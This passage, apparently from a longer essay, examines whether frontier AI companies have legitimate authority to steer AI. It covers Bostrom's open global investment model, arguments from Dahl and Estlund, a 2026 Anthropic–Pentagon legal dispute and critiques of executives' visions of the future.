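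A better reply from defenders is that private development keeps the technology and the means of coercion in separate hands, so the state can restrain the company and the company can refuse the state. When one organisation has both, no outsider can restrain it or refuse it. This is a good argument against nationalisation but not against licensing or inspection, because the power to stop a model does not give a government the use of it. Much of the appeal of premise 4 comes from treating control by one state as the main alternative, but most critics are asking for private development under public rules.

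Amodei doesn't defend unaccountable companies either. Asked on *60 Minutes* in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one", and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). He prefers some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he expects to take years. But Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, so the companies would be in charge during the period that matters most. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition that draws its authority from democracy weakens that authority when it excludes most of the world from writing the rules.

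### Open global investment

Bostrom's "open global investment" model is the most developed attempt to keep private firms in the lead while spreading control more widely. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government. People and governments worldwide could buy shares in these companies, with each foreign government perhaps allowed up to 20%. The home government could block unsafe products and halt the development of more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

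Bostrom regards the present arrangement as a rough approximation of the model. He offers the model as an option to compare with others and is not strongly convinced that it is best. It relies on property law, which already works, and gives powerful people in many countries a financial reason to leave the arrangement alone. A rival government that owned part of the leading company might also feel less need to race against that company.

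Three alternatives are named after earlier projects. A new Manhattan Project would put one government in charge. The second is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund and run together. The third, Intelsat, began as a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Its member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the network and used it. The table compares the three models, largely on Bostrom's assessment.

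| Model | Safety | Inclusiveness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Company and government can each block a model, but rival firms may still race | Anyone with savings can buy in; poor people have little influence | Close to the present system; investors can pay |
| Manhattan Project | Only the government can block a model; rivals abroad have more reason to race | Excludes 95.8% of the world's people | Needs huge public funds; existing firms would resist |
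| CERN | Staff from many countries make secrets hard to keep; rival projects can continue | Member states share control | Slow to set up; needs public funds |
| Intelsat | Rival projects can continue, as the Soviet Union's did | Member states share control and profits, mostly by investment | Needs a treaty; members expect a return |

Bostrom's model has one clear safety advantage over a Manhattan Project, which is that a dangerous AI model would need the approval of both the company and the government. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom called this "something of a dual veto structure". But the safety of the arrangement depends heavily on how many companies there are. A single company could pause to test its safeguards, while one with competitors close behind might lose the race by doing so. However, having only one company would also concentrate power in the way that premise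 4 warns against. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

Property law may also be more reliable than a treaty. The United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, then cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. One commenter asked whether this would work in China, where investors have weaker protection. Bostrom answered that a Chinese company would fit the model only if foreign investors could rely on their property rights. This keeps the definition consistent but doesn't address what to do if a Chinese firm takes the lead.

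Measures that protect investors from the state can also make a company harder to stop, a problem Bostrom gives less attention. He suggests spreading data centres across several countries, and even letting groups of foreign governments switch off American ones if the United States seized the company. He also hopes that elites with shares will oppose "confiscatory government interventions". The same elites would have reason to oppose an order to halt a profitable model, and a company with computers in ten countries could more easily defy such an order.

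The model does best on feasibility, mainly because it requires so little change. This is an advantage if transformative AI is only a year or two away. Feasibility is a weaker defence of the model's fairness, since the people who would find the model easiest to accept already own the companies.

### Can a share stand in for a vote?

Bostrom's argument about inclusiveness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is plausibly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be about 0.96. Share ownership is very unequal, but by this measure ownership of a nationalised American project would be more unequal.

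This comparison works better for profits than for power. Bostrom's example allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes each. If one share in a thousand did and the rest carried one vote, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have just over half the votes. At Anthropic, if the votes outside the founders' 50.1% were spread as unevenly as shares are worldwide, the Gini coefficient for voting power would be about 0.95 to 0.96, and nearly all of the advantage over a nationalised project would disappear.

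Small shareholders also tend not to vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) describes many of them as disengaged, which leaves important decisions to an unrepresentative few. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also decide for many other people. But savers usually choose a fund for its costs and returns, and few know how it votes.

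Citizens get one vote each because the law binds them all, however little they own. Even perfectly engaged shareholders get votes only because they put in money, and they can profit from a risk that falls on people who own nothing. Bostrom replies by comparing open global investment with the realistic alternatives. A poor person in a low-income country would have no formal say in an American government project or a privately held company, but under open global investment a charity or government fund could at least buy shares on that person's behalf.

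One LessWrong commenter, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules and that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily. Such taxes could spread the money but would not give anyone else a say in what the company builds.

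*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes a remedy for disengaged shareholders that it attributes to critics of the current system, an "investor assembly" modelled on the randomly selected citizens' assemblies that some governments consult. A public fund could go further by holding shares for every resident of a country and letting a random group of residents decide how to vote them. That would come much closer to a democratic vote, but at Anthropic the founders could still outvote the fund on every general shareholder matter.

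## Whether expertise gives a firm the right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or seriously affect other people, and competence is the skill to make them well. A retired judge may know more law than anyone still on the bench but cannot send a burglar to prison. Frontier firms plainly have a good deal of competence. To conclude that they may therefore steer AI for everyone, one has to accept three claims:

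1. Some decisions about AI are better than others.
2. The firms know better than the public which decisions those are.
3. Whoever knows best may decide for everyone else.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against the second and the philosopher David Estlund against the third, both long before today's AI companies led the field.

### Guardians and bosses

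In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl took up Plato's idea that specially trained guardians should rule because they know what is good for everyone. Nuclear strategy looked like the best modern case for guardianship, because a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people and few citizens understood the weapons. Dahl answered that a guardian would need moral understanding as well as technical skill. A physicist can calculate how many people a warhead would kill, but cannot use physics to settle whether a government should threaten to kill them to deter an attack. Technical skill is also narrow, so an expert on missile guidance may know little about politics in Moscow.

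Dahl did not object to delegation. A patient can let a surgeon decide where to cut and still refuse the operation. Likewise, the public can leave many decisions to experts, as long as it sets the terms and can take the power back. Dahl thought Americans had never really had that kind of control over nuclear weapons, even though they elected their government. His argument therefore counts against some governments as well as companies.

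The argument that expertise alone doesn't give someone the right to decide carries over to AI fairly easily. A company's tests may show how much a model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Whether faster medical research justifies that risk depends on how one weighs the patients against the possible victims, and knowing how to train a model doesn't help with that. The argument is weaker for almost purely technical questions, such as whether the barriers around an unreleased model will hold, and an engineer who built them should have a large say in those.

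In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others, even on moral questions, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and imagines replying to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, power over other people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. A devout Catholic and a secular utilitarian might both believe that moral experts exist, but each could reasonably reject the experts the other would name.

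Knowledge still matters in Estlund's account, because if fairness were enough, a government could settle everything by tossing a coin. He thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to do better than chance, in a way people can accept without first agreeing on who is wise. Similarly, a jailer must release a defendant whom the jury acquits, even if the jailer is sure the defendant is guilty, but would have no such duty if the jurors had tossed a coin.

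The best defense of the companies uses an example from Estlund's own book. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders but would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give the attendant authority. An AI company might claim to be in the same position, since danger is close and few people know what to do. If one of its models escaped onto outside computers, the company could reasonably tell the computers' owners to switch them off for an hour. But the attendant did not cause the crash, and the attendant's authority ends when help arrives. Frontier firms are building the systems they warn about, and their decisions could last for decades.

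### What companies can contribute to democracy

*The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) examines whether companies could at least make the international governance of AI more democratic. Citizens have little influence over international bodies, so political theorists have long hoped that charities and campaign groups could speak for them. In AI governance, however, the most prominent private participants are AI companies.

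The two political scientists distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". A democratic agent makes policy on behalf of people who have authorised it, directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their governments appoint members of the European Commission. An agent of democracy strengthens values such as accountability and transparency but has no right to decide for anyone. An AI company that publishes honest accounts of its models' failures could be an agent of democracy, but even faithfully passing on the public's worries to international negotiators would not make it a democratic agent, because nobody has authorised it to represent them.

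Erman and Furendal describe three sorts of authority that private bodies can hold. Epistemic authority comes from being a trusted judge of what counts as knowledge, market authority from economic power, and moral authority from pursuing widely admired goals. AI companies have the first two. Governments have usually delegated power to bodies with moral authority, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that bodies with epistemic authority might one day receive similar mandates, but they call the prospects for companies with market authority "bleak".

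This last step is less secure than the rest. Governments already authorise private classification societies to inspect ships on their behalf, although shipowners pay the societies' fees. A legislature could in principle give an AI company a public mandate too. The company's financial interests would be a good reason for caution, but they would not rule it out. The legislature would decide what the mandate covered and when it ended, which is the kind of delegation Dahl allowed, but frontier firms have no such mandate to steer AI's future.

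### "No one voted for this"

The consent objection applies first to the decision to build the technology at all. Lovely argues that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist. Anthropic once worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to gather suggestions from about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude. Lovely regards such exercises as little better than market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers.

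The philosopher Émile Torres makes the objection more angrily in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governing board, and Torres points out that this never happened. Torres also imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, whereas AI executives who give sizeable odds of human extinction continue their work.

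Torres has less support for the prediction that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. The essay cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people who are concerned about AI may want strict rules for it without wanting to abolish it. Lovely asks the narrower question of whether any country's public would vote to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A general survey about AI in daily life doesn't show how people would vote on that.

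Defenders of the market reply that societies don't normally put technologies to a vote. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, defends the fact that nobody elected Amodei. Nobody held a referendum on the printing press or the smartphone, and people decided for themselves whether to buy them. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) horrified many people before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and it might well have lost a vote. Requiring majority approval for every invention would let the majority veto things that only a minority wants to use.

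This is a good argument when the people who buy the product are the ones who take the risk. Leaded petrol put other people at risk too. It went on sale in the United States in 1923 and gave drivers smoother engines, but children living beside busy roads breathed the lead whether or not their parents owned a car. After several workers died making the additive, a federal committee examined it and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. For decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on its safety. The best-informed people worked for companies that a ban would have hurt, and the United States did not fully ban the fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

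Democracies have also sometimes put a technology to a vote. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. Such decisions can end in approval too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on some genetic engineering experiments while a panel of residents studied the risks. The panel recommended allowing the work under extra safety rules, and the council agreed.

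Some uses of frontier AI mainly affect the customer, as a smartphone does, while others harm people who never chose the product, as leaded petrol did. A student who relies on a chatbot for a bad essay is mostly harming their own interests. But an attacker could use the same model to disable the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the company. Anthropic can hardly argue that its customers' consent is enough, because it warned investors in its prospectus of catastrophic risks to humanity as a whole.

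Still, not every model needs a referendum. Voters usually leave the approval of medicines and reactors to officials who answer to them. Defenders of the companies can add that legislatures gave a kind of permission when they chose to regulate frontier AI rather than ban it. This argument is fair for products on sale, but it is much less convincing for models that companies use internally, because legislators can't have permitted something they don't know about.

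### Speaking for future people

Anthropic's directors must consider the long-term benefit of humanity, which presumably includes people not yet born. Those people cannot vote, buy shares or sue, so they cannot authorise anyone to represent them. In Erman and Furendal's terms, neither a company nor a parliament can be their democratic agent.

Elected governments have a mixed record of looking after future generations. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Wales has had a similar commissioner since 2016, who can review and advise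 public bodies but cannot overrule them.

Founders who control their company's shareholder votes may find it easier to plan decades ahead than politicians facing an election. But founders face short-term pressure too, since a rival may release a better model next month. They can also misjudge what future people want more freely than politicians can, because nobody from the future can contradict them. If there are enough future people, almost any sacrifice in the present can seem justified for their sake.

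One clear advantage of elected governments is that future people eventually get to vote. Someone born in 2030 can vote in 2048 for legislators who will repeal the laws of 2026, but will have no vote on who sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Being able to vote helps only if the earlier decision can still be undone, so the safest way for anyone to act for future people is to make decisions they can reverse.

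It also matters which future people a company has in mind. Torres quotes Amodei's suggestion that AI could let people "radically modify human biology", and suspects that he and Altman are working for a future of digital "posthumans" rather than for humanity. The quotation describes a possibility, so it is weak evidence of a plan. But Torres is right that choosing what sort of beings should inherit the world is a moral decision, and Dahl's argument fully applies to it.

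### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's judgment conflicted with the wishes of the elected U.S. government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

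That autumn the Department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei answered two days later that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so.

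On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

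Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under one of the laws can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for the company in March, while the appeals court refused to step in, citing "an active military conflict". The courts' final rulings also differed.

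| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the refused contract term |
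| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts' disagreement over retaliation is harder to explain by the wording.

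The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in defence work. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

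The government's best argument is that civilians whom the public can vote out should control the armed forces. Hegseth said the military's destiny belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". If every supplier could add its own conditions, company boards would make part of the country's defence policy. Anthropic's conditions might appeal to many people, but another supplier could refuse to let the army use its software to defend an ally. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to public law, as a democracy should.

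Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Department could phone the company in real time to request an exception, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, added a technical reason for distrust. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his finding that the Department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to withhold functions the military needed. Anthropic makes new choices each time it trains a model, and Katsas wrote that the Department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

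The evidence for this fear was weak. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once the military had it, and that the Department and outside cloud companies tested each new model before use. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, but any danger from that would exist with every AI supplier.

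Anthropic's best argument is that an expert can turn down a job without claiming authority over the client. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said there were many other suppliers. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer moved to block the use of its products in lethal injections, which state legislatures had authorised. That made executions harder to carry out, but it gave Pfizer no power over whom the courts sentenced to death.

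Anthropic's two restrictions don't rest equally on expertise. The company said Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, which is the sort of thing a developer should know. It also made a technical point about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended. But its larger objection was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may well be true, but it is a political judgment, and in a democracy Congress should decide how much surveillance Americans live under. Anthropic could still decline to take part in surveillance before Congress acted.

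Anthropic's argument would be weaker if the Pentagon had no other supplier, because a refusal by the only company with a decisive technology would work much like a veto, rather than the inconvenience it is when there are several suppliers. Amodei hopes a careful firm will be at the front, and the further ahead that firm got, the closer it would come to having such a veto.

Judge Lin accepted that the Department could choose its supplier. If Hegseth had simply ended Anthropic's contract, the government would have had the stronger case. Trying to cut the company off from every defence contractor is much harder to justify. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being called a national security threat. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the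 majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

### Obeying a president and answering to the public

Trump presented the dispute as a choice between a "Radical Left AI company" and the elected government. A president's authority comes from an election, but democratic oversight also involves legislatures that make the law, courts that apply it and citizens who can find out what happened, all of which an order from the executive may bypass.

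American telephone companies faced a similar choice after the attacks of September 2001. AT&T helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants. Qwest reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court's approval. AT&T was more obedient, but it helped the executive avoid the courts. Qwest remained fully subject to any law Congress passed or order a judge issued.

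Anthropic's position in 2026 was closer to Qwest's. It refused a demand from the executive and then went to court, where it has so far won one case and lost another. The executive was less willing to justify its actions. Congress had required the Secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Department had considered, and Hegseth's letters to congressional committees didn't describe any. Anthropic saw the documents behind one of the designations only after it sued.

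But Anthropic's refusal was no substitute for oversight. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed, so the restrictions on military AI now depend partly on which company the Pentagon picks. A statute on AI surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used, and voters could vote out legislators who got it wrong.

### Handing decisions to AI

The argument from expertise came up again in November, this time with AI as the expert. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing disease or preventing disasters, it would be irrational and perhaps unethical for people to keep control. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia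 ruled by god in a box". Mills relied heavily on unnamed sources, and some of the executives who objected run rival companies. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control of AI.

Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd". In a statement quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. This is very close to Estlund's position that wisdom, however great, does not give an expert the right to rule, and the point applies to machines as well as people.

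He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of praising human control while building much the same products. The distinction is useful but can blur. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined, as one possible future, AI systems distributing resources according to their own judgment of what to reward in people. A welfare office that lets a model decide one claim has delegated a task. If the model decides ten million claims, the patterns in its decisions become the welfare policy, and elected officials are still governing only if they can inspect and change those patterns.

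Critics think the statement leaves out the decisions that matter most. Lovely replied that Amodei, in discussing democratic governance, has not addressed whether the public wants this technology built. Amodei has also been vague about when democratic input would begin. In a February podcast he suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out its principles, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." Lovely concludes that Amodei would never accept full subordination to any government, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since Amodei has called for new laws and has taken his dispute with the Pentagon to the courts.

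A more serious objection is that powerful AI may arrive before joint oversight does. Amodei concedes that companies may need to slow or stop deployment when AI helps develop its successors without adequate human supervision, but Congress has not yet passed a law establishing who decides when supervision is inadequate.

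## How company visions of the future create authority

People may come to treat a company's expertise as a right to decide for others, although expertise gives it no such right. Some scholars of science and society argue that company leaders encourage this when they publish visions of the future. A chief executive who describes a world transformed by AI also suggests, often implicitly, who should transform it.

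### Imaginaries and vanguard visions

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009. They later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring. Their first cases were national visions of nuclear power. American officials presented it as a dangerous force that a responsible state could contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a route to national development. Each government attached much the same technology to a different picture of a good society, with the state in a leading role.

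Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a picture of the future that a small group promotes before most people have accepted it. He studied synthetic biologists who hoped to make living cells as easy to engineer as machines. A vanguard vision can become an imaginary if enough people adopt it and institutions start to plan around it.

Imaginaries and the visions of vanguards both differ from forecasts, which events can prove wrong. In "The Intelligence Age", an essay of 23 September 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024) reported the line the next day in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. This is a loose forecast, since two thousand days would run to March 2030 and five thousand to June 2038, and Altman added that it might take longer. An imaginary also defines which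 future is worth wanting, so people can still believe in it after a predicted date is missed. Members of a vanguard are also working to make their own prediction come true.

Advertising is meant to persuade customers to buy a particular product. Altman's essay didn't announce a product, and a vanguard needs the support of officials, researchers and voters as well as buyers. In practice the categories overlap, since the same essay can be used to make predictions, inspire readers and sell products.

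### Four operations in two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's essay of about 1,000 words with one ten times as long that Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Barkett reads both closely to see how the wording supports the position of the person who wrote it, and finds four rhetorical operations that both essays use.

Amodei and Altman each reject the role of prophet and then take it on. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then imagines AI defeating most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. Barkett's example from Altman is weaker, because Altman's admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" only acknowledges a risk. A better example is his remark that the coming future is too bright for anyone writing today to "do it justice". He still tries to describe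 it, and VentureBeat quotes him on "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics".

Company visions also present AI as the next stage of history. Altman traces progress from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and explains the latest step in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this account hides years of choices by particular companies and investors. The objection is a little unfair, because Altman's next sentence adds that people kept putting more resources into deep learning.

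Amodei argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness lead eventually to democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get it there faster. Barkett thinks this makes opposition to AI look like a moral error. But the passage is about political values. Amodei is more direct about the technology near the start, where he writes that its basic development "seems inevitable" because of "powerful market forces". Here he gives a cause that readers can dispute rather than appealing to destiny.

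Company leaders also admit risks without changing their conclusions. On jobs, Altman writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and missing data, then guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes a guess look like a calculation. But Amodei also uses it to reject the idea of an overnight transformation and to explain why he is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease.

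Barkett misreads Amodei on politics. He takes the essay's phrase "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, as a projection of liberal democracy's permanent triumph. Amodei wrote only that a successful strategy by democratic countries "could optimistically lead" there. Amodei saw "no strong reason" to think AI would favour democracy by itself, and called democracy's triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

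Finally, Barkett argues that both authors make their companies seem indispensable without naming a commercial interest. They use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the people building AI. Altman warned that if computing power stayed scarce, wars could break out over AI and it could become a tool for the rich, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. OpenAI itself needed vast amounts of computing power, so the warning made something the company wanted to buy appear to be something the world needed.

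Amodei rarely mentions Anthropic. Barkett counts two mentions, though there are at least three, and argues that Amodei only needs to describe a future that nobody could reach without a company like his. But Barkett goes too far in claiming that neither author mentions the commercial dynamics of AI. Besides the remark about market forces, Amodei writes that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what you already own.

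Barkett's account of how the essays create authority is deliberately, though only partly, circular. The essays carry weight because the people who wrote them run leading AI companies, and the same claims from an anonymous blogger would carry almost none. Readers who accept the vision then have a reason to see running such a company as a qualification for shaping the future. Barkett writes that the essays help construct "the authorized steward of humanity's technological future", a role that no legislature created and that the companies are ready to fill.

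Rival companies usually try to sound different, so Barkett takes the similarity between the essays as a sign that this kind of writing comes from the companies' position and not only from their leaders' personalities.

### Public language beyond the essays

In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) examined 44 texts by and about OpenAI, including magazine articles, podcasts, congressional testimony, leaked emails, patents and the company's own posts. They conclude that OpenAI's leaders want it to be both the creator and the gatekeeper of AGI. The paper argues that the leaders pursue this goal by drawing on several anxieties at once: a new Cold War with China, a superintelligence that threatens freedom, and global problems that only advanced technology seems able to solve. The leaders also present OpenAI, which began as a charity, as neutral infrastructure for a free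 market.

In a 2023 post, Altman and two colleagues wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. "So we have to get it right," they concluded. Even if nobody could stop superintelligence, it would not follow that OpenAI should build it, but the word "we" makes this easy to miss. In 2025, the company similarly argued that $175 billion was waiting to be invested in AI projects and would go to Chinese-backed ones if the United States didn't attract it.

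Nieborg and colleagues also describe OpenAI as seeking "self-beneficial constraints". They argue that it regularly asks democratic governments for regulation but defines the dangers in ways that favour the solutions its business needs. This claim is plausible, and harder to dismiss than one based on a single essay because it draws on a range of texts. However, the researchers do not report how many of the 44 texts contain each theme, or whether any contradict their account. Some of the texts are journalists' accounts, which may reflect journalists' interests as much as what OpenAI wants to say.

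In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) studied what people said about OpenAI rather than the company itself. They collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts and 1,700 X posts from around the time of Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. They mapped which hashtags appeared together and who reposted whom, then read samples closely.

Researchers found three industry imaginaries on LinkedIn. In "Techno-Hagiography", named after the genre of saints' lives, users praised Altman as a lone genius and even a Hercules. "Longtermism" usually means a philosophical view about the moral importance of the far future, but here it refers to talk of a coming AGI that people must either align with human values or fear. "Regulatory ambivalence" combines calls for rules with doubts that governments are competent to write them.

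Stanusch and Rogers identify two ways these visions deflect criticism, which they call premediation and preclusion. If someone complains that a company's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, a reply that uses premediation is that superintelligence will soon transform work altogether, which makes the complaint look small. A reply that uses preclusion is that bias is a serious problem and the company's own experts are the best people to fix it. This second reply is very close to what Barkett found in the essays, since the speaker accepts the criticism and turns it into a reason to rely on the company.

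Critics had their own visions. On X, some demanded urgent government action, and others attacked the dominance of white men in the industry. Stanusch and Rogers conclude that the industry's "monopolization of the future is not (yet) complete". Part of the contrast between the platforms probably comes from how Stanusch and Rogers gathered the posts. They searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, but on X they followed people from organisations found through Google searches such as "AI justice", "AI ethics" and "AI harms", which were bound to turn up critics.

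The LinkedIn posts show people outside OpenAI repeating a flattering story about its leader. They are weaker evidence that those people believed it, because many were also promoting courses, companies or their own skills.

### What would count against the theory

Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers received the essays, and describes the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary. In Hilgartner's terms, they are vanguard visions. Close reading cannot show whether such visions change what the public or its legislators do.

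Barkett also can't separate the effect of the companies' position from that of the genre. Both texts are hopeful essays about technology, written by chief executives for a general audience. To find out what running an AI company contributes, one would need to compare them with similar writing by people who don't run one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented intelligent machines as humanity's natural successors in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, decades before frontier AI companies existed. At least one of the four operations therefore doesn't depend on running an AI company.

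Fundraising may explain much of the rest. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered why Altman published his essay when he did, and noted that OpenAI was then raising more than $6 billion. The round closed nine days after the essay appeared. The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* called the essay "an investor pitch in the shape of a philosophical essay". A company raising money has good reason to call its technology inevitable, so that investors fear missing out, and to stress the benefits to humanity, so that regulators relax.

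Barkett accepts that fundraising helps explain the essays but finds this explanation incomplete, because the essays also help to create the role whose interests they serve. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict much the same sentences. Their predictions differ for a company that hardly needs outside investors. Google pays for its AI research largely out of advertising profits, yet Demis Hassabis, who ran its DeepMind laboratory, said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. His statement is some evidence that fundraising is not the full explanation, although Google has shareholders to please and researchers to recruit.

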